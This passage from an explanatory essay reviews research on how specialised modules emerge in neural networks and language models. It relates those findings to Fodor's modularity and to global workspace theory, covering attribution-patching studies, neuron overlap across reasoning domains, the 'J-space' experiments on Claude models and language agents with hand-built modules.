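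Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported a similar result for vision in 2022. Networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed separate systems for each, although their design contained no such division. A separate face system in an adult brain is therefore weak evidence for an innate face module, though the result does not settle whether infants have one.

### Sparsity, noise and competition

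More recent experiments have varied training conditions to find out what makes parts specialise. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, added a penalty for having many connections. They trained a network with three hidden layers to apply five arithmetic rules to pairs of numbers, *a* and *b*, including *a* + *b*, *ab* and *a*(*a* + *b*). They then estimated how much each weight contributed to each rule, and calculated a score that is high when the important weights mostly serve a single rule.

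Without the added penalty, the score for the deepest hidden layer was 0.277 at the end of training. With a fairly strong penalty it was 0.883, and doubling the penalty again did not raise it further. The effect was much weaker in the first layer, where the rules still shared a lot of processing. This makes sense because all five rules start from the same two numbers and need different answers only at the end.

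Shi and colleagues got strong specialization when the penalty on each weight was proportional to its size, but much less when it was proportional to its square. A squared penalty favours spreading a job over several weights. Two weights of 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total, while a single weight of 1 has a penalty of 1. It also puts very little pressure on weights that are already small, so weak connections between tasks can survive. An unsquared penalty keeps pushing small weights towards zero and can remove those connections.

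*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) shows that adding noise to a network's units during training can produce separate pathways. The network had to solve four unrelated problems, each with one input and one output. It could do so through four separate pathways, but there are far more solutions in which early layers mix the inputs and later layers separate them again. Ordinary training and training with noise of a constant size both produced mixed solutions. When the noise grew with a unit's activity, as it does in real neurons, training produced four separate pathways.

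To explain this, they calculated how much noise in a single hidden layer adds to the error on average:

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, |h_j|^{\alpha}$$

Here σ sets the strength of the noise, *h*<sub>j</sub> is the activity of unit *j*, and *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight from that unit to output *i*. If α is 0, the noise has a constant size, and the formula no longer depends on activity and becomes a penalty on squared weights. This penalty is the same whether the inputs are mixed or separate, so it does not push the network to separate them. If α is 1 or 2, a unit that is highly active and has strong outgoing connections adds a large penalty, which the network can reduce by using units that each respond to only one input.

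As Qian and colleagues increased activity-dependent noise in a small network, the pathways became more separate but the answers became less accurate. Separation also required a lot of training data, and the amount grew exponentially with the number of independent problems. Separation did not occur at all in a network whose units simply added up their inputs, even with this kind of noise. Activity-dependent noise therefore encourages specialization only under certain conditions, and the task was unusually easy to divide.

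Competition can have a similar effect in a network that recognises images. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer into 4 to 16 modules. For each image, only the module with the strongest response stayed active. Training rewarded the network for clearly choosing one module for each image and for using all the modules about equally across many images. Classes in the same broad category, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same module about three times as often as chance would predict. The part of training that controlled the choice of module did not use the class names. Accuracy on the main set of images stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

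Competition produces specialists by amplifying small advantages, but without the reward for using every module, the same feedback can produce a single generalist instead. A module that responds slightly more strongly than the others receives more images, learns more from them and responds more strongly still, until it handles every image. In a layer with eight equal modules, this would leave only an eighth of the layer in use.

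Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version in which all the modules stayed active. These modules came to prefer different classes too, but they relied on one another and did not work well alone. A preference for one kind of input is therefore not enough for a workspace, which needs specialists that can do their own work.

### Separate structure without separate function

These experiments measure modularity in two ways. A network is structurally modular if its connections fall into clusters, with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters. It is functionally modular if its parts do different jobs. The two occurred together in Qian and colleagues' network because each pathway had its own problem to solve.

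Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman argued in 2025 that separate structure does not guarantee separate function. If two groups of units have few connections between them but receive the same information, both may learn to do a bit of every task. According to Rossigneux and Haroun, research on simple networks suggests that specialisation also depends on limited resources and the network's overall design. They describe an earlier method that forced the weights of an image-recognition network into clusters, which made the network less accurate and did not give the clusters distinct roles in the task.

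Function can also separate before structure does. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks while penalising two groups of units for carrying the same information. The tasks included remembering two independent yes-or-no values and separating two mixed signals. The groups' activity became distinct earlier in training than their connections did, and the connections were only moderately modular at the end. The researchers suggested that specialised function may drive structure to reorganise. The order of events fits this idea but does not prove it, because the penalty acted directly on activity.

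Fodor's fixed-architecture criterion reflects his expectation that specialised processing depends on specialised wiring. In artificial networks, a diagram of connections is an unreliable guide to the number of specialists, because clearly separated parts may not divide the labour between them, and specialists may appear while the wiring is still mixed.

### Modules hidden in mixed responses

Looking at individual units can also be misleading. Suppose a network handles two unrelated quantities, *a* and *b*, with two units whose activities are *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Both units respond to both quantities, and disabling either one disrupts both. But adding the two activities gives 2*a*, and subtracting them gives 2*b*, so removing the sum could erase all the network's information about *a* and leave *b* intact.

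Saha and colleagues looked for modules of this kind in networks with mixed responses. They first assigned whole units to each of two tasks, then tried combinations of units, using either a rotation of the network's activity or a more flexible linear transformation. In each case they disabled the part for one task and measured performance on both. Their score is high if disabling each part impairs its own task and spares the other.

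| How the parts were defined | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated combinations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Flexible linear combinations | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network had seemed to contain no modules, and searching for a better way to divide its units raised the score only to 0.08. Analysing combinations of units revealed a clear separation, though a weaker one than in the softplus network. This is good evidence of separate functions because Saha and colleagues intervened on the network and checked the effects on data they had not used to find the parts.

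The researchers found something similar in image-recognition and language models, but their evidence there is less direct. In one image model, combinations of units could separate a picture's content from its artistic style, while individual units barely could. The researchers checked which pictures each combination treated as similar, but they didn't disable anything, so the result shows that the information is separable without showing that the model uses it separately.

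A specialist hidden in this way would have no unit of its own, so it would fail any strict test for dedicated circuitry. It could still supply a workspace with results, because a translator that learns the right combination can read *a* from the two units as easily as from one. Shared units are also an imperfect sign that two specialists will interfere, because two tasks can use the same units at the same time if they use different combinations of them, at least until strong activity pushes the units to the limits of their range.

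### A language model from its first training step

Most of these studies examine networks after training, or at a few points during it. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained the language model Pythia-410M from scratch and examined it at every step early in training. They used attribution patching, a method Han and colleagues had already used to map trained models, on 14 tasks in language, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people's minds. For each task, they estimated how much each neuron helped the model prefer the right continuation of a sentence, and listed the top 1 per cent of neurons.

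Their main comparison was between two tasks that required matching a noun to the word before it, as in "this dog" and "these dogs". One used nouns with regular plurals and the other used nouns with irregular ones, such as "mice". Before training, 15.3 per cent of the neurons on one task's list were also on the other's. This was about 3.6 times the baseline, which Li and Li took from the overlap between each of these tasks and a third, in which an adjective came before the noun.

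During training, the overlap stayed roughly level and then rose sharply twice. In one run, the rises came at about steps 19 and 80, and the second brought the overlap to more than half. In the other, they came at about steps 24 and 75. Neurons kept joining and leaving the shared group, but a small core of 165 was present after both rises.

The findings are preliminary. They come from only two runs of one fairly small model, and the runs differed in numerical precision and perhaps in other respects. Both sharp rises occurred only in language tasks. The model was barely learning the physical and social tasks at that stage, so there may have been nothing to organise. The learning rate was also increasing throughout, and Li and Li did not repeat the experiment with a different schedule.

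The initial overlap may arise because the prompts for regular and irregular nouns are nearly identical, and a random network will respond similarly to similar input. This shared response is not yet a specialist for grammar. Li and Li argue that interference between tasks cannot have caused the pattern, because the pattern was there before learning. Their argument is reasonable for the initial overlap, but interference could still help to explain how specialised parts develop afterwards.

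The measurements also complicate the idea that parts specialise because they receive a stronger error signal. The neurons shared by the two successful tasks received more than twice the total gradient of those for the adjective task, which the model hardly learned. But the training method rescales gradients before it changes the weights, and the weight changes were about the same size in both groups. Larger corrections therefore don't explain the shared neurons' success, which may have come from the direction of the corrections or from other neurons that used their output.

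Like the innate biases that Karmiloff-Smith called domain-relevant, the initial pattern may influence where a specialist forms. But a domain-relevant circuit has properties that suit it to a certain kind of input, and nothing in the study shows that the shared neurons were especially suited to grammar. In one run, only 53 to 64 per cent of the neurons that ended up on a task's list had helped with that task after the first step. If neurons are about equally likely to help or hinder at the start, chance alone would give about half.

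The better comparison is with the architectural constraints that Elman and colleagues described. About 40 per cent of the neurons on the lists for regular and irregular nouns were in the model's first layer, and this proportion hardly changed when Li and Li altered the text or trained the model. The general layout may therefore influence where processing takes place without containing any rule of grammar. Testing whether the untrained network contributes anything more specific would require tasks that share a grammatical rule but have very different prompts. Li and Li have designed 22 tasks that would help to separate these factors but have not yet run the experiment.

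## Specialised parts in language models as workspace specialists

Brain scans suggest that people use four largely separate networks to understand a sentence, solve an equation, predict whether a falling glass will break and guess how a friend feels. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, asked whether language models divide these kinds of work in the same way. They tested six openly available models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks: 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 8 in language, and 9 each in physical and social reasoning.

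Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Similarly, a prompt in which Ali has just won a competition should lead to the answer that he feels joyful, and one in which he has just lost it to the answer that he feels sad. The researchers kept a task for a given model only if the model got both versions right in at least 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

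### How attribution patching works

To find out whether a neuron matters for a task, a researcher can run the model on one prompt, give the neuron the activity it would have had on the other prompt, and see whether the answer changes. The models in this study have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons of the relevant kind, so testing them one by one would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all of them at once:

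1. Run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activity.
2. Subtract each neuron's activity on the alternative prompt from its activity on the original.
3. Calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in the neuron's activity would change the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one.
4. Multiply the two numbers.

In symbols, the score of neuron *i* is

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

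where *z* is the neuron's activity and *m* is the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and a gradient of 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A second neuron might respond to the difference twice as strongly but have a gradient of only 0.01, which gives it a score of 0.03. It detects the plural, but the choice of verb hardly depends on it.

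Han and colleagues summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The scores are approximate, because a gradient describes small changes and the replacement may be large. The researchers therefore also intervened on the neurons directly.

### Overlap and selective damage

The overlap between two tasks' neurons averaged 12.9 per cent if the tasks belonged to the same domain and 3.0 per cent if they did not. These are Jaccard overlaps, meaning the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list has 1,000 neurons, an overlap of 12.9 per cent means about 229 shared neurons, and 3.0 per cent means about 58.

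An overlap of 58 neurons out of 1,000 is small, but two lists of that length drawn at random from a million neurons would share only about one. Important neurons cluster in certain layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance, but only to about ten even if they all came from the same tenth of the network. So the domains are mostly separate but share many more neurons than expected by chance.

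The researchers intervened on the top neurons for one task while testing the model on a different task. They set those neurons to the activity that the second task's alternative prompt would have produced, which pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
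|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning strongly influences the headline averages because its many tasks supply about two thirds of the within-domain comparisons. If the four domains had equal weight, the average loss within a domain would fall from 25.9 to about 19 points. The result for social reasoning is the weakest, and its difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

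Han and colleagues also asked one of the models how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the language neurons disabled, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. With the physical reasoning neurons disabled, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew the wrong conclusions. This is only one example, but it has the form of a double dissociation.

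The separation depends on how many neurons one counts. With the top 5 per cent instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. In one model, disabling the top 5 per cent lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and by nearly 17 points elsewhere. The models therefore seem to have small, fairly specialised groups of neurons within a much larger population that many tasks share.

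### Whether the prompts explain the pattern

Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording. Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical ones mention objects and materials, so the neurons might reflect the prompts' topics rather than how the model solves the tasks.

To check this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks but got both versions right in fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs in each kind of reasoning. This is worse than guessing, because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Since GPT-2 can represent the meanings of words about people and objects, the division between kinds of reasoning seems to require the ability to do the tasks. But GPT-2 also differs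 from the other models in size and training, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

A second check used four measures of how similar the prompts were, from shared vocabulary to a model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. The researchers sorted the tasks into four groups by each measure and by shared neurons, then scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Sorting by shared neurons scored 0.78, and the best similarity measure scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted, although this difference was much smaller with the sentence-meaning measure. Similar content therefore probably explains only part of the pattern.

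The claim that the models mirror the human brain needs more caution. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has scanned people doing many of these tasks, so they assigned tasks to brain networks partly by what each network is generally known to do. The models also learned from human text, which may discuss feelings and equations in different places. Even so, the study is good evidence that specialists can form without the pressure to save energy that brains face, because nothing penalised active neurons in the models.

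### Parts that several tasks share

Other research has found that language models often reuse the same parts for different tasks. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. They found a feature (a pattern of activity with a recognisable role) that helps add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature was also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic, such as when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number.

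This illustrates Anderson's distinction between what a circuit does and what it is used for. The feature always contributes to the same sum, whether the sum is part of a maths problem or a bibliography. The finding does not contradict Han and colleagues, since their language and social tasks did not require addition. But it suggests that a "formal reasoning" neuron may be dedicated to an operation that happens to be common in formal reasoning, and that different tasks would have made it look less specialised.

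Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024), studied attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. They compared the heads used to work out who received an object in a short story with those used to name the colour of an object in a list, and found that about 78 per cent were the same. Han and colleagues examined only the neurons in the layers between attention steps, so both studies could be right about the parts they measured. Attention heads may be shared across tasks more than those neurons are.

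Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) found only partial support for a single language specialist. They compared tasks that depend on linguistic form, such as grammar, with tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. The circuits for the two groups overlapped little, but so did the circuits for different tasks within the form group. Hanna and colleagues did find a separation between the groups when they tested how well a circuit for one task could perform another. Han and colleagues object that the reasoning and recall group combines abilities that the brain keeps apart. This is reasonable, but it does not explain why the circuits for the form tasks overlapped so little with each other.

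Counting shared neurons may also understate how separate two functions are. Saha and colleagues found that they could separate syntax from meaning in language models by analysing combinations of neurons, although the same individual neurons took part in both.

On the four properties that the fixed-architecture criterion combines, these specialists have a learned origin and partly dedicated circuitry. Their weights usually stay fixed while people use the model, so in one respect they change less than any specialist in a living brain. Their composition varies more, because the prompt can assemble existing parts into a temporary process. In seven of Han and colleagues' physical tasks, for example, the prompt gave two scenes labelled with outcomes such as "absorbs" and "reflects", and the model had to label a third. The prompt sets up this small classifier without changing any weights, and the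 classifier lasts only as long as the prompt.

### Does training count as evolution or learning?

A language model's specialists are already in place when a user starts a chat. Whether they count as innate depends on whether training is more like an animal's evolution or its learning during its lifetime.

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour depends on brain wiring shaped by evolution. A colt, for example, can walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned from a large number of examples. Zador also argued that training an artificial network does the work that evolution and learning do together in animals. On this view, a newly released model resembles a newborn colt, and whatever it then picks up from the prompt is its learning.

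Cameron Buckner's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) gives an empiricist account of such systems. Buckner accepts a good deal of built-in structure, including separate modules for faculties such as perception, memory and imagination, but holds that this structure is general and that knowledge of particular subjects comes from experience. On this view, a trained network's knowledge of grammar would be learned. Robert Long's *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* examines how the dispute between nativists and empiricists applies to machines. In their case, the dispute is about how much structure a system needs before it starts to learn, so the answer depends heavily on when one takes learning to start.

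Zador's own argument points to a large difference between training and evolution. Evolution has to pass its results through the genome, and a human genome holds about 6 billion bits of information. Listing the destination of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 37 bits per connection, or 3.7 quadrillion bits in total, around 600,000 times what the genome holds. Genes can therefore specify only general rules for wiring a brain, and development has to determine the rest. Training has no such bottleneck, because a copy of a model receives every weight exactly.

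Elman and colleagues doubted that genes ever specify the fine-grained connections that innate representations would require, but a model's weight file does specify them. If training counts as evolution, a deployed model is a much better example of innate representation than any known animal.

Fodor's contrast between triggering and learning supports counting a model's specialised parts as learned rather than innate. Training text does more than trigger their development, because it supplies the facts about plurals, insults and falling glasses that the model comes to use. Copying the weights afterwards does not change where their content came from. Similarly, an instant duplicate of a literate person could read immediately, but it would be strange to call that ability innate.

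The specialists are therefore better described as learned and then copied. One could call them innate by counting a copy's first use as its birth, but this would not change the copy's weights or what they can do for a workspace.

### Processing outside a proposed workspace

Selective damage shows that parts of a system contribute to different tasks, but not that they compete for a workspace or use what it broadcasts. A row of pocket calculators, each built for one operation, would pass Han and colleagues' test perfectly, even though they exchange no information, because breaking one would leave the others working.

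Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the workspace itself in Anthropic's Claude models. They began with reportability, because people can normally put into words whatever they are conscious of. As a model processes text, each layer updates a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. The researchers measured how a small change in this vector at one layer would affect the final vectors from which the model chooses words, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

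$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the vector at layer ℓ for the token at position *t*, and *t*′ is that position or any later one. Averaging identifies what a pattern of activity generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect in one context. This method, the "Jacobian lens", gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the layer's vector space. The "J-space" is the activity that a few of these directions can account for. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity.

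Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the J-space did more than prepare words for output. They gave the model the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps redirected the answer in 70 per cent of fifty prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

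The experiments on what happens outside the J-space are more informative about specialists. In one, the model was given a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. Whatever keeps the model's sentences in Spanish evidently does not rely on the J-space to determine the language.

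Another experiment used lines of text that all broke at about the same width. To continue such a text, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. The model did this well without any numbers appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the number appeared there, and changing it from the forties to the sixties changed the answer. The same change did not affect where the model broke its lines when it was only continuing the text.

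The process that counts characters is probably the best candidate in these studies for a workspace specialist. Training produced it, it runs without the proposed workspace, and it can supply a result when a task requires one. It also resembles the automatic skills that Baars described. But Gurnee and colleagues have not explained how the count gets into the J-space, so it is unclear whether the count has to compete for entry.

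Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested it on fourteen kinds of task. This barely affected its ability to judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions or find an answer in a passage. Its performance on translation, writing sonnets and multi-step reasoning fell below that of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. According to Anthropic, the J-space is not involved in most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and using correct grammar.

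These automatic processes are a poor match for Han and colleagues' groups of neurons. Grammar survives when the J-space is suppressed, as one would expect of a language specialist, but multi-step reasoning does not, even though Han and colleagues also found neurons specialised for reasoning. Those neurons might depend on the J-space for their input, or some of them might help to write to it. The two research teams studied different models, and nobody has yet combined their methods. A good test would be to change the contents of the J-space and measure how each specialised group of neurons responds.

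### Competition and broadcast

Gurnee and colleagues looked for competition between contents by blending the input for two countries, so that a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" ended in a mixture of both. In early layers, the activity varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it usually settled close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them, which resembles ignition in the brain.

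The J-space also has a limited capacity, though its size depends on how it is counted. About 25 word directions are active at a typical moment. But when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at once across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the model read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after it had read the first few, including those it had not yet reached. The researchers concluded that the many words together represented one idea, the category of animals.

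To test for broadcast, the researchers checked whether different processes could use the same content. They replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to suit China. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. The swap failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. They also found a small set of attention heads that carry J-space contents from one position to the next. When they disabled these heads, the model's rate of reporting a concept they had planted in its activity fell from 54 to 9 per cent.

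Some later processes read from the J-space, which is part of what specialists in a workspace must do. But information in these models moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result that enters the J-space halfway through the network can reach the second half, at the same or later positions, but it cannot reach the first half until the model has produced a word and reads it as new input. Han and colleagues found that language neurons, unlike reasoning neurons, were also common in the early layers. If Claude has a similar layout, its early language processes cannot receive the broadcast directly.

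Within a single pass through the network, the J-space does not meet Butlin and colleagues' condition that a broadcast reach every specialist, though it might meet Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's weaker condition. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the words the model generates and then takes as input could count as part of the workspace's activity. This would feed the workspace's output back into the network, but only one token at each step.

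### How workspace theorists replied

Anthropic invited several outside researchers to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) called the finding a landmark for the study of consciousness. They stressed that the network's design contains no division between encapsulated modules and a workspace, and that its training does not explicitly require one. They think the division appears because it is useful for flexible planning.

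Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious about the half of this claim that concerns specialists. They write that they provide no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of clearly encapsulated modules, and that a language model has no obviously separable input processors. Their experiments support a distinction between information that is widely available and information that is not. They provide much less evidence about how the second kind is organised, and so about whether specialists handle it.

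Dehaene and Naccache also listed several differences between language models and the brain. The human workspace sustains its contents through loops of activity, which a language model largely lacks. In their first draft, they wrote that nobody had yet shown ignition in the J-space. Anthropic then added experiments with mixed inputs, and Dehaene and Naccache noted that these pointed to all-or-none selection. They said it was still unclear whether the capacity limits resemble human ones.

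One of their differences is that their theory predicts the brain's workspace has its own neurons with long-distance connections, while the J-space uses the same units that carry everything else. They attribute the brain's arrangement to physical constraints and regard such details as "largely irrelevant" to whether a machine could process information consciously. If two of the theory's main developers do not require dedicated units for the workspace, it would be hard to insist that the specialists need them.

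Their reply is informed but not entirely independent, because they discussed the work with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while it was in progress, and Anthropic added analyses partly in response. It appeared in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, alongside comments by Butlin, Long and two colleagues and by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda repeated some of the experiments on an openly available model and replicated some of the findings, which matters because Anthropic had studied only its own systems.

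### A language agent with modules designed by hand

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider programs that build specialists out of a language model, rather than searching for specialists inside one. These programs, called "language agents", surround a model with ordinary software that stores observations, beliefs and plans as text and controls when the model is consulted about them. In 2023, for example, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put agents of this kind in a simulated town, where they stored memories of one another, planned their days and revised their plans when circumstances changed.

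Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that existing language agents would need only simple changes to have a global workspace. Perception, belief and planning would be separate modules that pass their results to a common store, instead of communicating directly in pairs. The software would select some of the results and send them back to the modules.

Such an agent meets the broadcast condition more easily than the J-space does. The program can add the workspace's contents to every module's prompt, including the prompt for the module that interprets what the agent perceives. If the agent has just decided to look for its keys, that module can then check the next scene for them.

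These specialists are partly designed and partly learned. A programmer decides in advance that there will be a planning module and what input it will receive, so its role is built in, much as Fodor thought a module's role was. But its ability to plan comes from the language model, which learned it. The modules may all call the same model with different instructions, in which case none has dedicated circuitry. Deleting the planning instructions would then remove the agent's plans but not its perception, while disabling the model's language neurons would cause errors in every module.

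One model can count as several specialists, because a specialist only has to do one kind of processing and exchange results with the workspace. A call to the model with planning instructions does this for as long as the call lasts. The instructions and stored plans remain between calls, so the software can form the same specialist again whenever the agent needs it. This gives the specialist the stability that long tasks require and makes it more reliable than Shanahan's temporary coalitions of brain processes, which have to reassemble themselves.

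### Copies of the same weights

Modules can share one model without interfering with one another the way tasks do in a shared brain circuit, because a computer can run several copies of the model at once. The copies have the same weights, but each has its own activity.

In Petri and Musslick's example, a network that has learned to name colours can no longer read a word aloud and point to its ink colour at the same time, because colour information leaks into speech. If one copy of the network reads while another points, the second copy's colour units are active but connect only to its own speech units, which the system can ignore. The two tasks can therefore run at the same time without conflict. A brain cannot run a second set of activity through the same synapses, because its connections and its activity occupy the same tissue.

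Within a prompt, a language model applies the same weights to every token, and each token has its own vector of activity. The model can therefore process the hundred words of a paragraph in parallel without needing a hundred circuits. At any one position, though, different kinds of processing must share a vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model could represent two simple concepts at one position, but had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while also representing another concept.

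Copying the network leaves some conflicts in place. Two copies still cannot use one loudspeaker at once, and their results still compete for a limited workspace. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If the perception and belief modules both misinterpret a word because the model learned it wrongly, their agreement adds little evidence that they are right. Two specialists that had learned separately might have corrected each other.

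Shared weights can also cause interference during learning. If a developer trains the model to plan better and then uses the new weights for every module, the perception and belief modules change as well, perhaps for the worse. Han and colleagues suggest that such interference is one reason why separate groups of neurons form inside a model. The developer could avoid it by training a separate set of weights for each module. The modules would then have dedicated circuitry, but they would take up more memory, and what one module learned would no longer help the others.
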